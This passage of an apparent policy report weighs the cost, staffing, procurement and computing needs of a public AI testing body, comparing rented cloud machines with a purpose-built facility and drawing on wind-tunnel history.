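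Testers also need to start building the next range before models have beaten the current one. If each range takes five months to build and testers want a new one every three and a half months, to match the large improvements that Tunguz counts, they will usually have one or two under construction. If each cost $1 million, mostly for specialists' time, the total would be about $3.4 million a year, or 4 percent of UK AISI's budget but a third of CAISI's.

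Hiring the specialists takes time as well as money. Even apart from the pay caps that deter AI researchers, filling a US federal job took about 100 days on average in 2023, according to the Office of Personnel Management. A developer on the 49-day schedule would release two models in that time. People who work on classified tests also need security clearances, which can add many months.

An agency doesn't need to employ everyone it needs for this work. UK AISI got help from a private company and from another part of the British government. But outside contracts require procurement, which can be slow. The Commerce Department spent 17 months contracting for its cybersecurity center, more than three times as long as UK AISI took to build Zero Energy. A public tester would do better to sign a few flexible contracts in advance and order work under them as new models appear.

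The total amount of testing may also have to grow. UK AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in roughly its first two years, about 15 a year. Segreto's count for early 2026 works out to about 46 releases a year. To examine all of them, a public tester would need roughly three times UK AISI's output, or tests that take much less staff time.

### Rented machines or purpose-built ones

A public tester could rent computing power from a cloud company instead of buying it. Renting would be the quickest way to start, and when better chips came out, the tester could switch to them without selling old ones.

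The cost depends on how often the tester uses the machines. By the earlier estimate, buying the 512 chips for CAISI+ would cost $6.4 million a year, before electricity, repairs and staff. Assuming a similar chip rents for $3 an hour, renting 512 of them costs $13.5 million for a full year but only $7.7 million for 30 weeks, which is enough for 15 two-week tests. Renting is cheaper for a facility that is idle more than half the time. For a busier one, the difference is too small to show which option is cheaper, given how rough these figures are.

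For most hacking tests, the model can stay on the developer's machines, so the tester only has to own or rent ordinary servers for the simulated network.

However, rented machines can make a test less realistic. In Zero Energy, UK AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well with nested virtualization, in which one simulated computer runs inside another. Cloud customers often face this problem because the machine they rent is usually already a simulated one. Dedicated servers, which testers can also rent, might have avoided it, but they cost more and are harder to get at short notice.

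Renting has other drawbacks. American aircraft makers that rented time in European wind tunnels had to fit into the owners' schedules, and the National Research Council thought that European competitors might get hold of their data. Makers of military aircraft mostly couldn't use the tunnels, for security reasons. A public AI tester that rented from Google or Microsoft would depend on a company that also develops models, and it would need special arrangements for classified questions or for model weights it had to guard itself.

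Those tests are the best reason to build a permanent facility, but only parts of it will last. One of NASA's wind tunnels at Ames, built in 1946, was still essential to American manufacturers in 1994. An AI facility's guarded rooms, power supply and cooling might also last for decades, but its chips would need replacing after about four years and its hardest tests after a few months. The builders should therefore provide more power and cooling than the first chips need, which is much cheaper than adding them later. During construction, the tester could start its unclassified work on rented machines.
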